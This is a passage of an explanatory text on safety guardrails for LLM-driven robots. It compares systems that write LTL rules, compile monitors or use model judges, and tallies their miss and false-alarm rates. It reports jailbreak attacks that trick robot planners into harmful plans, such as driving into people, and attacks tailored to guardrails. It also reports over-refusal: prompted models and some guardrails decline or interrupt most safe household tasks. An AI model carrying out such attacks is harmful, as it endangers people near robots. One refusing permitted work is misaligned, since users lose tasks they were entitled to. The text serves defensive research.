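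## Language models that write the rules

Few engineers would think to write a rule about knives on low tables, but most would agree to a general rule such as "do not leave anything where it could injure a child". An ordinary program can't enforce that rule as written. A language model can interpret it for a particular kitchen and write a narrower rule, such as "the knife may not go on the low table", which the program can then apply to every action.

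Unlike a model that judges actions, a model that writes rules receives only the principles and the scene, so a persuasive request or a plausible plan can't influence it. People can also read its rules. But a mistake in a rule affects every later action until somebody replaces the rule.

### RoboGuard, step by step

The best-documented system of this kind is RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built for mobile robots with a language-model planner. Engineers give it a description of the robot's skills and a few general rules. In the main tests there were three: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. While the robot works, RoboGuard goes through these steps:

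1. The robot's mapping software maintains a graph of the surroundings. Each node is either a region the robot can drive to or an object, and people count as objects. A link between two regions means that the robot can drive from one to the other, and a link between an object and a region means that the robot can reach the object from there.
2. A separate language model reads the graph, the skills and the general rules. It reasons in writing about how each rule applies to this scene, then writes one or more LTL formulas for it.
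3. A program joins the formulas with "and" into a single specification, $\phi_{\text{safe}} = \phi^{(1)} \wedge \phi^{(2)} \wedge \dots \wedge \phi^{(n)}$, and converts it into an automaton.
4. The program runs the planner's proposed actions through the automaton in order. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry out the plan.
5. Otherwise the program discards the plan and returns $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ alone.

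Ravichandran and colleagues call the second model the "root of trust" because it writes the rules without ever receiving the user's request. A user who persuades the planner to do something harmful therefore can't use the same request to influence the rules.

The formulas refer to actions by pairing a skill with a place or object in the graph. A robot with one skill, "goto", and two regions has two such propositions, goto(region_1) and goto(region_2). If the first region is a construction site, the model might write

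$$G\,\neg\text{goto(region\_1)}.$$

Because the plan consists of the same propositions, the program can compare the two directly, without another language model to interpret the plan. It only has to check the automaton's last state, since a plan that breaks a "never" rule leaves the automaton in a state it can't recover from, like state E in the stove example.

RoboGuard's published algorithm accepts or rejects a plan as a whole, although Ravichandran and colleagues write that the system follows the user's wishes as far as safety permits. After a rejection, only a list of restrictions remains, with no task, and a robot can satisfy most such lists by standing still.

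The same design could handle the knife in the kitchen. Given a graph that contains a knife and a child beside a low table, and a skill called "place", the model could derive $G\,\neg\text{place(knife, low\_table)}$ from the rule against harming people, so no engineer has to anticipate low tables. But the child has to be in the graph, and the rule has to change when the child moves to another table. In a demonstration on a physical robot, RoboGuard wrote no restriction about people while its map was empty, then added one against driving at a person once the robot discovered one.

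### Results with and without written reasoning

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard mainly against prompts that trick the planner into harmful behaviour, because these attacks produce dangerous plans far more reliably than ordinary use does. The tests covered seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into a person, each in ten wordings and three kinds of simulated surroundings. Both the planner and the rule-writing model were GPT-4o.

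| Test in simulation | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks completed | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful requests carried out, no attack | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful requests carried out, strongest attack prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |

Attacks tailored to RoboGuard succeeded in 2.5 to 5.2 percent of cases. In a test of 35 harmful requests on a wheeled robot, the strongest attack worked every time without RoboGuard and never with it. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute RoboGuard's perfect result to the test scenes being easier than those they could generate in simulation.

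The 100 percent result for safe tasks is less impressive than it sounds, because few of the ten tasks for each type of surroundings, such as inspecting a plant or counting chairs, required anything resembling a forbidden action. A kitchen robot has to approach people to give them soup. If rules can describe only where the robot goes, approaching someone to serve them looks the same as approaching to run into them, so a rule that prevents collisions may also prevent serving. A supplementary test came closer to this problem. With rules for disaster response, which left out privacy, the robot still completed safe tasks such as assessing injured people. Engineers can evidently avoid some false alarms by choosing general rules that suit the job.

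The written reasoning in step 2 made the system harder to attack. In the simulated office building, the strongest attack succeeded in 4.3 percent of cases against the full system and 12.8 percent when the model had to write formulas without reasoning first. Ravichandran and colleagues also raised the model's temperature, which makes its output more random. The success rate stayed the same when the model reasoned in writing but rose to 25.7 percent when it did not. One likely explanation is that many rules depend on an intermediate conclusion. To restrict access to a hammer, for instance, the model has to recognize that the hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool.

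Each RoboGuard check uses one language model call and about 4,300 tokens. This is practical before each plan but too slow for motion commands. Ravichandran and colleagues also acknowledge that LTL is poorly suited to fast movement and anything else that depends on physical dynamics, so RoboGuard does not help with the sliding pan.

### A guarantee about the generated rules

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the enforcement step always returns an output that satisfies $\phi_{\text{safe}}$, whatever the planner proposes. The proof doesn't cover whether $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ describes safe behaviour, and they acknowledge that safety depends on how well the generated formulas match what the designer means by safety. Since the program enforces every formula correctly, they trace the remaining failures to formulas that the model omitted or got wrong, usually because the rule involved time or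 an object's less obvious uses.

One formula about time shows how this can happen. For rules against blocking or obstructing a region, the engineers' prompt tells the model to write formulas of one particular form. Applied to a doorway, it gives

$$G\big(\text{goto(doorway)} \rightarrow F\,\neg\text{goto(doorway)}\big).$$

A robot that must not block a doorway should leave it promptly, but $F$ means "eventually". On a finite plan, the formula fails only if going to the doorway is the last step, so the robot could stay there for any number of steps before leaving.

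There is also a second problem, because the proposition describes an action and not the robot's position. The planner's skills include asking the user a question. A plan that drives to the doorway and then asks a question doesn't end with "goto(doorway)", so it seems to pass even though the robot is still standing in the way. A formula that keeps the doorway clear needs a predicate for position:

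$$G(\text{at\_doorway} \rightarrow X\,\neg\text{at\_doorway}).$$

This requires the robot to be gone at the next step. (If steps can be long, a time limit would be better.)

The pattern comes from the prompt, so a more capable model that followed the prompt faithfully would make the same mistake, and the theorem would still hold.

### Rules from laboratory manuals

RoboGuard starts from principles a few words long. Laboratories already have pages of specific rules, and *LabGuard* translates these into monitors. Its model doesn't write logic from scratch. It fills in a form with six fields, as in this example for hydrochloric acid:

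| Field | Value for "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations" |
|---|---|
| Type of rule | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions covered | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Predicate | The destination must not already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block |

A compiler then uses the rule's type to choose a ready-made check from a library. The other fields set when the check runs, what it looks for and what it does.

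To train and test the model, the team collected 203 rules: 71 from laboratory safety manuals, 62 from hazard statements in the chemical database PubChem, 50 that experts wrote for robot controllers, and 20 from reference works. Paraphrases brought the total to 812 examples. Five people reviewed each example, and a majority decided its correct form.

The hardest test used rules from a type of source that was missing from the training data. The team compiled each system's translations into monitors and ran them in a simulated laboratory:

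| Translator | Predicates exactly right | Unsafe events | False interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without training | 11.4% | 39.5% | 11.3% |
| Hand-written text patterns | 15.8% | 34.2% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B without training | 16.3% | 32.4% | 8.7% |
| *LabGuard* (trained Qwen3-8B plus text patterns for substances) | 23.1% | 23.8% | 6.2% |

*LabGuard* reports in its abstract that unsafe events fell from 39.5 to 23.8 percent "after monitor compilation". Both figures come from robots with monitors, although the phrase could suggest that the first comes from a robot without them. The higher figure is for the same model before training. Hand-written text patterns did better than that untrained model, so they are the fairer baseline. Compared with them, *LabGuard* removed about three in ten unsafe events.

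The monitors help even though more than three quarters of their predicates differ from the correct ones, mainly because the library already contains most of the logic. If the model correctly identifies a rule about incompatible chemicals that applies to pouring, the ready-made check supplies the rest. The model was much better at recognizing which actions a rule covers than at getting the predicates right, scoring 79.4 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed and extra actions.

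A replay of recorded scenarios supports this explanation. A looser score that gives partial credit for predicates fell from 87.5 percent on rules from the same sources as the training data to 20.4 percent on rules from unfamiliar sources. Yet the monitors caught almost the same share of unsafe scenarios, 58.6 percent in the first case and 58.2 percent in the second. The wording of the predicate evidently made little difference to what these monitors did. This is a strength of the form, but it also limits the system to the dangers its library covers.

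Of the 70 unsafe scenarios in the same replay, monitors built from the model's translations caught 41, and monitors built from correct translations caught 54. Translation errors therefore account for 13 of the model's 29 misses. No monitor in the library could have caught the other 16, as the previous section explained.

All of this took place in simulation. In a separate test of dangerous pouring, the full safety layer reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per run, but limits on workspace, joints and speed contributed most to the reduction. Those limits did not need to be translated from English.

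### Well formed and wrong

A parser can confirm that a formula has matching brackets and uses the operators correctly. It can't confirm that the formula means what somebody intended. Take the instruction "After lighting the burner, stay at the stove unless someone takes over." In LTL, with "light" true at the step when the robot lights the burner, this is

$$G\big(\text{light} \rightarrow (\text{at\_stove}\; W\; \text{takeover})\big).$$

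Each of the following formulas is also valid LTL:

| Mistake | Formula | What the robot has to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Unless" becomes "and not" | $G((\text{light} \wedge \neg\text{takeover}) \rightarrow \text{at\_stove})$ | Be at the stove when it lights the burner, after which it may leave |
| The timing is lost | $G(\text{light} \rightarrow F\,\text{at\_stove})$ | Nothing new, since it is already at the stove when it lights the burner |
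| The if-then is reversed | $G((\text{at\_stove}\; W\; \text{takeover}) \rightarrow \text{light})$ | Light the burner again at every step if it stays at the stove |
| The if-then disappears | $G(\text{light} \wedge (\text{at\_stove}\; W\; \text{takeover}))$ | Light the burner at every step, whatever its task |
| A predicate has the wrong name | $G(\text{light} \rightarrow (\text{near\_cooker}\; W\; \text{takeover}))$ | Never light the burner unless someone takes over at once, if unknown predicates count as false |

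People would soon notice the last three mistakes because the robot couldn't work normally. The first two are more dangerous because the robot appears to obey a rule about staying at the stove, and its monitor reports no violations when the robot walks away. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance.

(The intended formula has a fault as well. It keeps the robot at the stove even after the burner is off, because the English sentence doesn't mention that case. A faithful translation preserves the gaps in the original.)

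Language models make all five mistakes. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) studied 112 requirements from two aerospace systems and found that GPT-4o translated "unless" as a simple negation, missed timing that the text only implied, and left out an if-then. In the last case, its later attempts built on the faulty formula and moved further from the intended meaning. The model was good at identifying the individual facts in a sentence but much worse at combining them into the right logical structure.

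### How often translations are right

The gap between valid and correct output is widest for PDDL. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which 96.1 percent of GPT-4o's planning problems were valid but only 24.8 percent matched the description they came from. For the best model trained for the task, 34.2 percent matched. For temporal logic, they report that leading models write valid formulas more than 90 percent of the time, but they found no study of open-ended tasks where models got the meaning wrong less than 10 percent of the time.

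*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports even lower figures for LTL. GPT-4o's formulas were equivalent to the intended ones in 8.3 percent of cases, or 14.7 percent with five examples in the prompt, and the paper's own system reached 27.8 percent. Most errors concerned names. The models received a list of allowed propositions, but they often wrote valid formulas with different names or with propositions that weren't on the list. Adding examples improved the format (valid formulas rose from 67.4 to 78.2 percent) more than the choice of propositions.

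Newer evidence is more encouraging. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (August 2026) found that current models translate many requirements accurately enough for practical use, with only a few examples and no special training. They did best when a requirement had a clear trigger, response and time span. But how difficult a requirement seemed was a poor predictor of how well the models translated it. Every model perfectly translated one requirement rated "hard", but several repeatedly reversed the if-then in another, an error that an engineer who checks only the complicated rules could miss.

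These studies used different requirements and different models, so the improvement since GPT-4o is hard to measure. The low figures in *NeuroNL2LTL* also come from deeply nested requirements. A simple prohibition such as "never go to region 1" has much less structure to get wrong, and most kitchen rules about blades, metal and chemicals could take that form. The evidence gives most reason for caution about rules for burners, doors and permissions, which can't be written as simple prohibitions.

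### Voting, stricter forms and human review

To reduce translation errors, *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) samples several LTL formulas for each command, groups those that are logically equivalent, and takes the largest group. Grouping by equivalence matches formulas that are written differently but mean the same thing, such as $G\,\neg a \wedge G\,\neg b$ and $G(\neg a \wedge \neg b)$. A program can test whether two LTL formulas are equivalent, so this step doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

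*SELP* then uses the chosen formula to restrict the planner as it generates the plan, so the plan must comply. Wu and colleagues report that the complete system, which also includes further training of the planner for its domain, improved the safety rate on robot manipulation tasks by 20.4 percent. That figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from voting.

Voting corrects occasional slips but not a misreading that the model usually makes. Suppose the model produces five independent translations, each either the right formula or the same wrong one. If each is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 84 percent of the time. If each is right only 30 percent of the time, perhaps because the model tends to reverse this if-then, the majority is right 16 percent of the time. Voting then makes the result worse, and the agreement among the translations gives engineers a false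 reason to trust it. Using different models would help only if they didn't share the tendency, and several models in the August study did.

A stricter output format prevents other mistakes. *LabGuard* rejects a form with a missing field, an unknown substance or a predicate that the compiler can't process. Training on examples reduced unsafe events from 39.5 to 28.7 percent. Restricting the model's output to valid forms during generation reduced them only slightly further, to 26.3 percent. *LTLGuard* (2026) combines a grammar for LTL with examples that resemble the sentence being translated. The improvement was largest for small models that knew little temporal logic.

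Checking names against a list would catch "near_cooker" in the stove example. No format check would catch the other four mistakes, because they use the right names and valid operators. Unlisted names were the most common type of error in *NeuroNL2LTL*.

Some requirements are hard to translate because they are badly written or ambiguous. One requirement in the *LTLGuard* test contains the words "if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover", and the team couldn't work out what it meant even with the correct formula. Others have several reasonable readings, but the test accepts only one. Dantas and colleagues describe systems that ask the user to clarify an ambiguous requirement, and others that break a long requirement into simpler parts before translating it. Both approaches reduce errors but don't guarantee a correct formula.

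The remaining option is for people to review the formulas. In tests by Yang and colleagues, some runs broke the constraints when the formulas were left uncorrected, but none did when experts corrected them. Review is practical for a laboratory manual, whose rules rarely change, but much harder for RoboGuard, which writes new formulas as the map changes, often while the robot is moving.

Engineers could instead approve patterns in advance, for example "never put [sharp object] on [surface within a child's reach]", and let the model fill in only the objects and surfaces, much as *LabGuard*'s model fills in a form. The model could still choose the wrong surface, but it couldn't reverse the rule. It also couldn't write a rule for a danger that fits none of the approved patterns, and covering such dangers was the main reason for using a language model.

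Reading a pattern isn't enough to approve it, since RoboGuard's engineers wrote the doorway pattern themselves and it was still flawed. A better test is to run each pattern on a few short plans that should obviously pass or fail. For example, a plan in which the robot drives to the doorway, waits there for ten steps and then leaves should fail, but the doorway formula would have let it pass.

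## Combining formal checks with model judgment

Formal rules and a model judge both fail, but often on different actions. For example, a kitchen robot's rules may not cover a knife left on a low table, and a judge may overlook a lit burner. An engineer who uses both has to decide which can stop the robot and what happens when they disagree.

### Either, both or a referral

Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 actions, 50 of them hazardous. Used alone, the rules catch 60 percent of the hazards and block 1 percent of the safe actions, so they let 20 hazards through and block about 10 safe actions. The judge alone catches 80 percent of the hazards and blocks 10 percent of the safe actions, so it lets 10 hazards through and blocks 95 safe actions.

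The strictest arrangement lets either check block an action. A hazard then gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, this happens to

$$50 \times 0.4 \times 0.2 = 4$$

hazards. A safe action runs only if both checks allow it, so the number of false alarms is

$$950 \times (1 - 0.99 \times 0.90) \approx 104.$$

The most lenient arrangement stops the robot only when both checks flag an action. Both flag $50 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 24$ hazards, so 26 get through, more than with the rules alone. But this arrangement blocks only about one safe action.

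The robot could also block actions that both checks flag, allow those that neither flags, and ask a person about the rest. This is a compromise between blocking when either check flags an action and blocking only when both do. If the two checks' errors are independent, the person would get about 125 questions, 22 about hazards and 103 about safe actions.

| Arrangement | Hazards let through | Possible range | Safe actions blocked | Possible range |
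|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20 | | 10 | |
| Judge alone | 10 | | 95 | |
| Either may block | 4 | 0 to 10 | 104 | 95 to 105 |
| Both must agree | 26 | 20 to 30 | 1 | 0 to 10 |
| A person settles disagreements, always correctly | 4 | 0 to 10 | 1 | 0 to 10 |

(The ranges show what can happen when errors are not independent.)

The last row gives the best result, assuming the person never makes a mistake. Four in five questions concern harmless actions, so people may get used to saying yes. If they approve a quarter of the 22 hazards, nine or ten get through in total, about as many as with the judge alone.

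The second check seems to add more or fewer false alarms depending on which check an engineer adds first. Adding these rules to the judge prevents six misses and causes about nine extra false alarms, while adding the judge to the rules prevents 16 misses and causes about 94. Real hazards are probably rarer than one action in twenty. If two in 1,000 actions were hazardous, as in the first section's example, blocking every action that either check flags would still stop about 109 safe ones.

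How the two checks are combined also determines which formal guarantees still hold. If both must reject an action to block it, the judge can allow an action that the shield would block, and the proof that the robot never breaks its rules no longer applies. If either can block an action alone, the judge can only add refusals, so every prohibition stays in force, but the judge may block an action the rules require. In the stove game, when the robot stands at the lit burner with one step left, the shield permits only turning the knob. If the judge blocks this action, perhaps because the knob is near a flame, the burner stays on. An engineer therefore has to exempt such actions from the judge's veto or include the judge's possible refusals in the shield's model.

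Rules can also classify each action as forbidden, permitted, or not covered, so that the judge only needs to see the actions that are not covered. Suppose the rules in the example explicitly permit 700 of the safe actions and, by mistake, five of the hazards. That leaves 15 hazards and about 240 safe actions for the judge, which misses three hazards and blocks 24 safe actions. In total, eight hazards get through instead of four, but false alarms fall from 104 to about 34.

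### When both checks fail together

When either check can block an action, the combined system can miss between 0 and 10 hazards, because the rules miss 20 and the judge misses 10. It misses none if the judge catches all 20 that the rules miss, and 10 if the rules also miss every hazard the judge misses. In that second case, the rules catch nothing the judge doesn't and add only false alarms.

Where a robot falls in this range depends on why the rules and the judge miss unsafe actions. The rules miss the knife because no one thought of low tables, which gives the judge no particular reason to miss it too. But if the microwave door hides the fork, both the rule's detector and the judge lack the information that it is there. Their errors also overlap if a language model writes the rules and a similar model judges the actions.

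Several studies have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, though on text questions rather than robots. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine model judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and using different model families or prompts did not remove the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

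These correlations can be put into the example. If the two checks have miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ and their misses have correlation $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

If the shield and the judge made independent errors, four hazards would get through. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an average correlation of 0.21 between language models' errors, which would raise the number to six. The 0.39 reported in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* would raise it to nearly eight. Hand-written rules probably share fewer errors with a judge than two language models share with each other, but only a test on the robot itself can show how many errors they share.

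The clearest measurement of rules and a judge side by side comes from software. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, describes a check on the commands that coding agents run, such as deleting files or sending data. It has 170 hand-written rules, and a language model, DeepSeek-V3, can review every command that the rules do not block. On 630 test scenarios, the error rates were these:

| Check | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
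|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Either may block | 0.3% | 4.8% |

If errors were independent, the rates would be about 0.1 and 5.2 percent, so the simple multiplication works fairly well here. In a set of this size, 0.3 percent is only one or two scenarios. Yang had already corrected the rules using these scenarios, so the rules look better here than they would on new ones. On a separate set of 300, adding the judge cut misses from 5.4 to 0.8 percent but raised false alarms from 2.3 to 9.0 percent. Many of the false alarms were routine commands, such as copying files to a test server, that the judge classified as risky without any information about the project.

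In a pilot on the same 300 scenarios, the judge checked only commands for which the rules gave an uncertain result. This kept about 80 percent of the reduction in misses with about 30 percent of the added false alarms. The miss rate was roughly 1.7 percent and the false alarm rate roughly 4.3 percent. If the judge can't be reached, the system sends the command to review instead of running it.

For robots, the closest equivalent is the test of WAtcher's guard, where adding the collision check made little difference to the number of hazardous trials. Most hybrids for household robots use a model for one part of the decision and a program for another, rather than running two separate checks like this.

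### SafeGate: unfamiliar hazards go to a person

In SafeGate, a language model looks for hazards, such as a knife beside a child, and a program decides how to respond. The model examines the command by itself, then in the specific room, then for the specific user. Each time, it checks for four types of hazard (physical, psychological, operational and consequential), which makes twelve categories in all.

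SafeGate then matches each reported hazard to a template from a hand-written library. Each template lists conditions that prevent the hazard. If the gate authorizes the command, a compiler fills in the actual objects and turns these conditions into rules the robot must follow during the task.

If a hazard has no template, the gate has no rule to enforce and refers the command to the user. The user can't authorize the command just by confirming it; someone must first add a template for the hazard. This partly solves the problem of incomplete rules, since the model exposes a gap whenever it names a hazard that has no template. But a hazard that the model doesn't name never reaches the template library. The design also requires the owner of a kitchen robot to write a safety specification, and even experts leave gaps in those.

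Obi and colleagues tested the decision to accept or refuse a command on 230 written tasks, using GPT-4o in SafeGate, in SELP and in RoboGuard. They also gave two models a plain prompt and the same choice of authorizing, rejecting or asking:

| System | Unsafe commands authorized, of 100 | Safe commands not authorized, of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 0 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0 | 73 |
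| SELP | 26 | 12 |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 |

GPT-4o by itself also authorized no unsafe commands, so the benefit of SafeGate's structure was fewer needless refusals and questions. Without fixed categories and a decision procedure, the model treated ordinary requests, such as fetching a towel from a shelf, as uncertain.

SafeGate referred 21 commands to a person: four safe, four unsafe and 13 ambiguous. It did worst on the ambiguous ones, such as bringing someone an unidentified bottle from the fridge. The benchmark defines asking a question as the right response to these commands, but SafeGate did so for only 28 percent of them, compared with 91 percent for GPT-4o alone. Obi and colleagues describe this as selective behaviour because they think SafeGate could work out the remaining cases by reasoning, but that is hard to reconcile with their labelling those cases as ambiguous.

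Zero unsafe commands out of 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6 percent, by the confidence formula used earlier for the pan that never slipped. The same team wrote the first templates and tested them on its own benchmark, so the library may fit these hazards better than those in an unfamiliar kitchen. SELP and RoboGuard were also at a disadvantage because they were designed to constrain plans and cannot ask questions.

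In another test, with 30 hazardous scenarios in a household simulator, SafeGate blocked all 30 and RoboGuard let 28 through. The test included no safe scenarios, so a system that blocked everything would also have scored perfectly. Obi and colleagues describe what happened in the trials on a physical robot but give no rates.

### RoboSafe: a model writes predicates and code runs them

*RoboSafe* uses a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write its safety checks, so no person has to write a template. Before each action, the model lists the objects in view with properties such as sharpness. It retrieves the three most similar cases from a memory that starts with eight examples. Using these cases, it reasons about the danger and writes predicates as short pieces of code, such as a test of whether the robot is holding a knife, a fork or a hammer. RoboSafe evaluates the predicates in Python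 and blocks the action if any of them signals danger.

The model also reads the instruction at the start and infers rules about the order of actions. A rule can require one action to come before another, to follow it within a set number of steps, or to follow it immediately. For the soup, the model might write that "turn off the stove" has to follow "turn on the stove" within two steps. When the robot is about to break such a rule, the system inserts the missing action and resumes the plan.

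Because the model writes the predicates, running them in Python is not an independent check. The system catches a hazard only if the model recognizes it and writes a correct predicate for it, so the catch rates multiply, rather than the miss rates as with two independent checks. If the model recognizes 90 percent of hazards and writes a correct predicate for 90 percent of those, the system catches at most 81 percent. Running the predicate as code does make the verdict repeatable and easy to inspect. New cases enter the memory if their predicates run without an error, so the memory can store predicates that test the wrong thing.

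In its own tests with three simulated household agents, *RoboSafe* cut the share of dangerous tasks carried out from 84 to 5 percent on average, while completion of safe tasks fell only from 96 to 89 percent. ThinkSafe, a simpler judge that evaluates each action, cut dangerous tasks to 8 percent, but the agents then completed only 24 percent of safe tasks. On long tasks with a requirement about order or timing, *RoboSafe* raised the share of safe plans from 10 percent to only 37 percent.

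An outside test gives a very different picture of the false alarms. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, attached six guardrails to the same simulated robot and gave it 300 safe household tasks from the benchmark that *RoboSafe* also used:

| | *RoboSafe*'s own test | Outside test, GPT-4o planner | Outside test, DeepSeek-V3.2 planner |
|---|---|---|---|
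| Safe tasks completed without the guardrail | 96% | 65% | 62% |
| Safe tasks completed with it | 89% | 11% | 21% |
| Safe instructions interrupted | not reported | 91% | 75% |

The outside test used different planners, which produced sequences of low-level actions. The guardrail checks every action, so its false alarms add up. If an instruction takes ten actions and the errors are independent, a false alarm rate of 21 percent per action would interrupt 91 percent of instructions. A modest change in how the model classifies individual actions can therefore make a usable guardrail unusable. The outside test can't show whether the cause was the new planners, the format of the actions or a difference in how Wang and colleagues set up the system.

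The two tests also gave different figures for the time RoboSafe adds. *RoboSafe* reports 0.15 seconds for checking and performing an action, compared with 0.13 without the guardrail. An extra 0.02 seconds is too short for a call to a large vision-language model, so this figure probably leaves out the time the model takes to write the predicates. Wang and colleagues found that RoboSafe added 22.8 seconds per task, the most of any guardrail they tested. RoboGuard added 7.6 seconds, and AgentSpec's hand-written rules added almost none.

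*RoboSafe* gave the best protection when prompts tried to trick the robot into causing harm. With the GPT-4o planner, the average rate of harmful outcomes was 47.7 percent without a guardrail, 35.6 percent with AgentSpec, 23.9 percent with RoboGuard and 5.8 percent with *RoboSafe*. With DeepSeek-V3.2, *RoboSafe* reduced the rate from 41.9 to 15.1 percent. But a guardrail that interrupts nine in ten safe instructions would probably stop most harmful ones too. AgentSpec, which gave the weakest protection, interrupted only 3.4 percent of safe instructions.

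The same study shows that giving one judge more information does not amount to adding a second check. Wang and colleagues ran EMBGUARD, the trained guard from the section on hazard judgment, on the robot's plans with and without a camera image. Adding the image lowered false alarms from 31 to 19 percent but raised the rate of harmful outcomes under attack from 20 to 31 percent. The judge became more permissive, but these figures are no evidence that it got better at telling safe plans from dangerous ones.

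### Four defences on the same instructions

*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, October 2026) compared four defences. Its main test has 97 instructions, most of which mix harmless requests with a harmful one. One is to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven running with its door open.

In the simplest defence, a model writes one plan and a separate model call acts as the single judge, reviewing the plan and sending it back for correction up to a fixed number of times. The second defence is RoboGuard.

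The third, SafePlan, comes from the team that later built SafeGate. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2025), in *SafePlan*, describe it as combining formal logic with step-by-step reasoning. Its conditions look like logic, for instance

$$\text{HarmTo}(a, e) \rightarrow \text{Forbidden},$$

where $a$ is an action and $e$ is whoever or whatever it affects. But no program determines whether "HarmTo" is true. The formulas are part of a structured prompt that leads a language model through legal and social rules, then the organization's rules, then the needs of the individual. SafePlan's screening of commands is therefore model judgment in logical notation.

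In SafePlan's own test of 621 commands, GPT-4o with an ordinary robot-planning prompt accepted 367 of the 494 unsafe commands and all 127 safe ones. With SafePlan, it accepted 31 of the unsafe commands and 78 of the safe ones. The test did not include an equally detailed safety prompt in plain English, so it can't show whether the logical notation helped.

Taheri and colleagues propose RuleGraph, a system that starts from six general principles, such as never physically harming anyone. A language model turns these into plain-English rules for the scene. It splits the instruction into parts, labels each part legitimate or not, and derives a safe goal from the legitimate ones. For each relevant rule, it then writes a separate plan to reach that goal, and a model call judges whether the plan obeys the rule. The system merges the plans in pairs, judging the result after each merge, until one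 plan satisfies all the rules.

In RuleGraph, a program also simulates every plan, but only to check that it is physically possible. The program rejects a plan to grab a cup when the robot's hand is full, but it would allow a plan to leave the oven on. All of RuleGraph's safety verdicts come from a language model, so it is closer to a team of judges than to a combination of formal checks and model judgment.

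All systems used GPT-4o. The second set of instructions in the table is entirely harmful, so the only correct response is to refuse:

| Defence | Harmful outcomes, 97 mostly mixed instructions | Harmful outcomes, attack-only set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 (100%) | 98.6% |
| Single judge | 14 (14.4%) | 4.3% |
| RoboGuard | 9 (9.3%) | 5.7% |
| SafePlan | 5 (5.2%) | 2.9% |
| RuleGraph | 0 (0%) | 0% |

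RuleGraph also carried out the harmless part of mixed instructions far more often than the others. It produced a correct plan for all 40 entirely safe instructions.

RoboGuard's failure on the oven instruction shows what can go wrong when a model writes the only rules. The rule should have stopped the robot from turning the oven on. Instead, the model wrote

$$G\,\neg\text{switchoff(oven)},$$

which forbids turning the oven off. RoboGuard then accepted the whole plan, including the hazard. This is worse than having no rule, because the automaton would now also reject a plan to turn the oven off and make the kitchen safe. Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that passed RoboGuard to a faulty specification of some kind. A separate judge that looked at the plan itself would at least have had a chance to object, because its verdict would not have depended on the rule.

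Another faulty specification required a carbon monoxide detector to end up on a closet shelf, as the harmful instruction had asked. In the original RoboGuard, the model that writes the rules never receives the user's request, so it would be unlikely to mention that shelf. The version used in this comparison may therefore have lacked one of RoboGuard's main protections.

The samples are also small. If RuleGraph and SafePlan were equally good but differed on five instructions, all five would favour the same system by chance one time in sixteen. Chance is very unlikely to explain the 14 to 0 lead over the single judge. RuleGraph's zero harmful outcomes in 97 are compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7 percent, and its zero errors on 40 safe instructions with a false alarm rate of up to 8.8 percent. Taheri and colleagues, who built RuleGraph, wrote the 97 instructions specifically to expose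 the weakness it addresses. A language model labelled the outcomes, and people checked the labels.

Replacing RuleGraph's graph of separate plans with one plan that had to satisfy all the rules at once raised harmful outcomes only from zero to two. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the earlier steps, which split the instruction and judge its parts. If so, a faster system could drop the graph, which requires many model calls, and keep most of the protection. In an example with three relevant rules, RuleGraph produces and judges five plans after seven preparatory steps. If each step takes one call, that makes at least 17, whereas RoboGuard needs one call to write its rules. At two seconds each, 17 calls in a row would delay the robot's first movement by about half a minute. That may be acceptable for a long chore, but the robot would have to wait again whenever a change in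 the kitchen affected the rules.

The choice of base model may matter more than any of these designs. Most of the results in this section depend on GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, or on models of similar age. When Taheri and colleagues repeated the attack-only test with the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, RuleGraph again had no harmful outcomes, but the order of the other defences changed. The single judge had a harmful-outcome rate of 2.9 percent, compared with 7.1 percent for SafePlan and 10.0 percent for RoboGuard.

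## What happens after an action is blocked

A check can correctly block an action and still leave the situation dangerous. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a pan of hot soup when a check detects a child ahead. If the arm freezes, the soup stays above the child's path, and if the gripper loses power, the pan may fall. Similarly, a robot that stops beside a lit burner leaves the burner on.

Most industrial machines come to a harmless standstill when their power is cut, and *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls them fail-passive. A two-legged robot needs power to balance, so it falls when the power is cut. Its safe state is standing still under active control, and no certified way of reaching that state exists yet.

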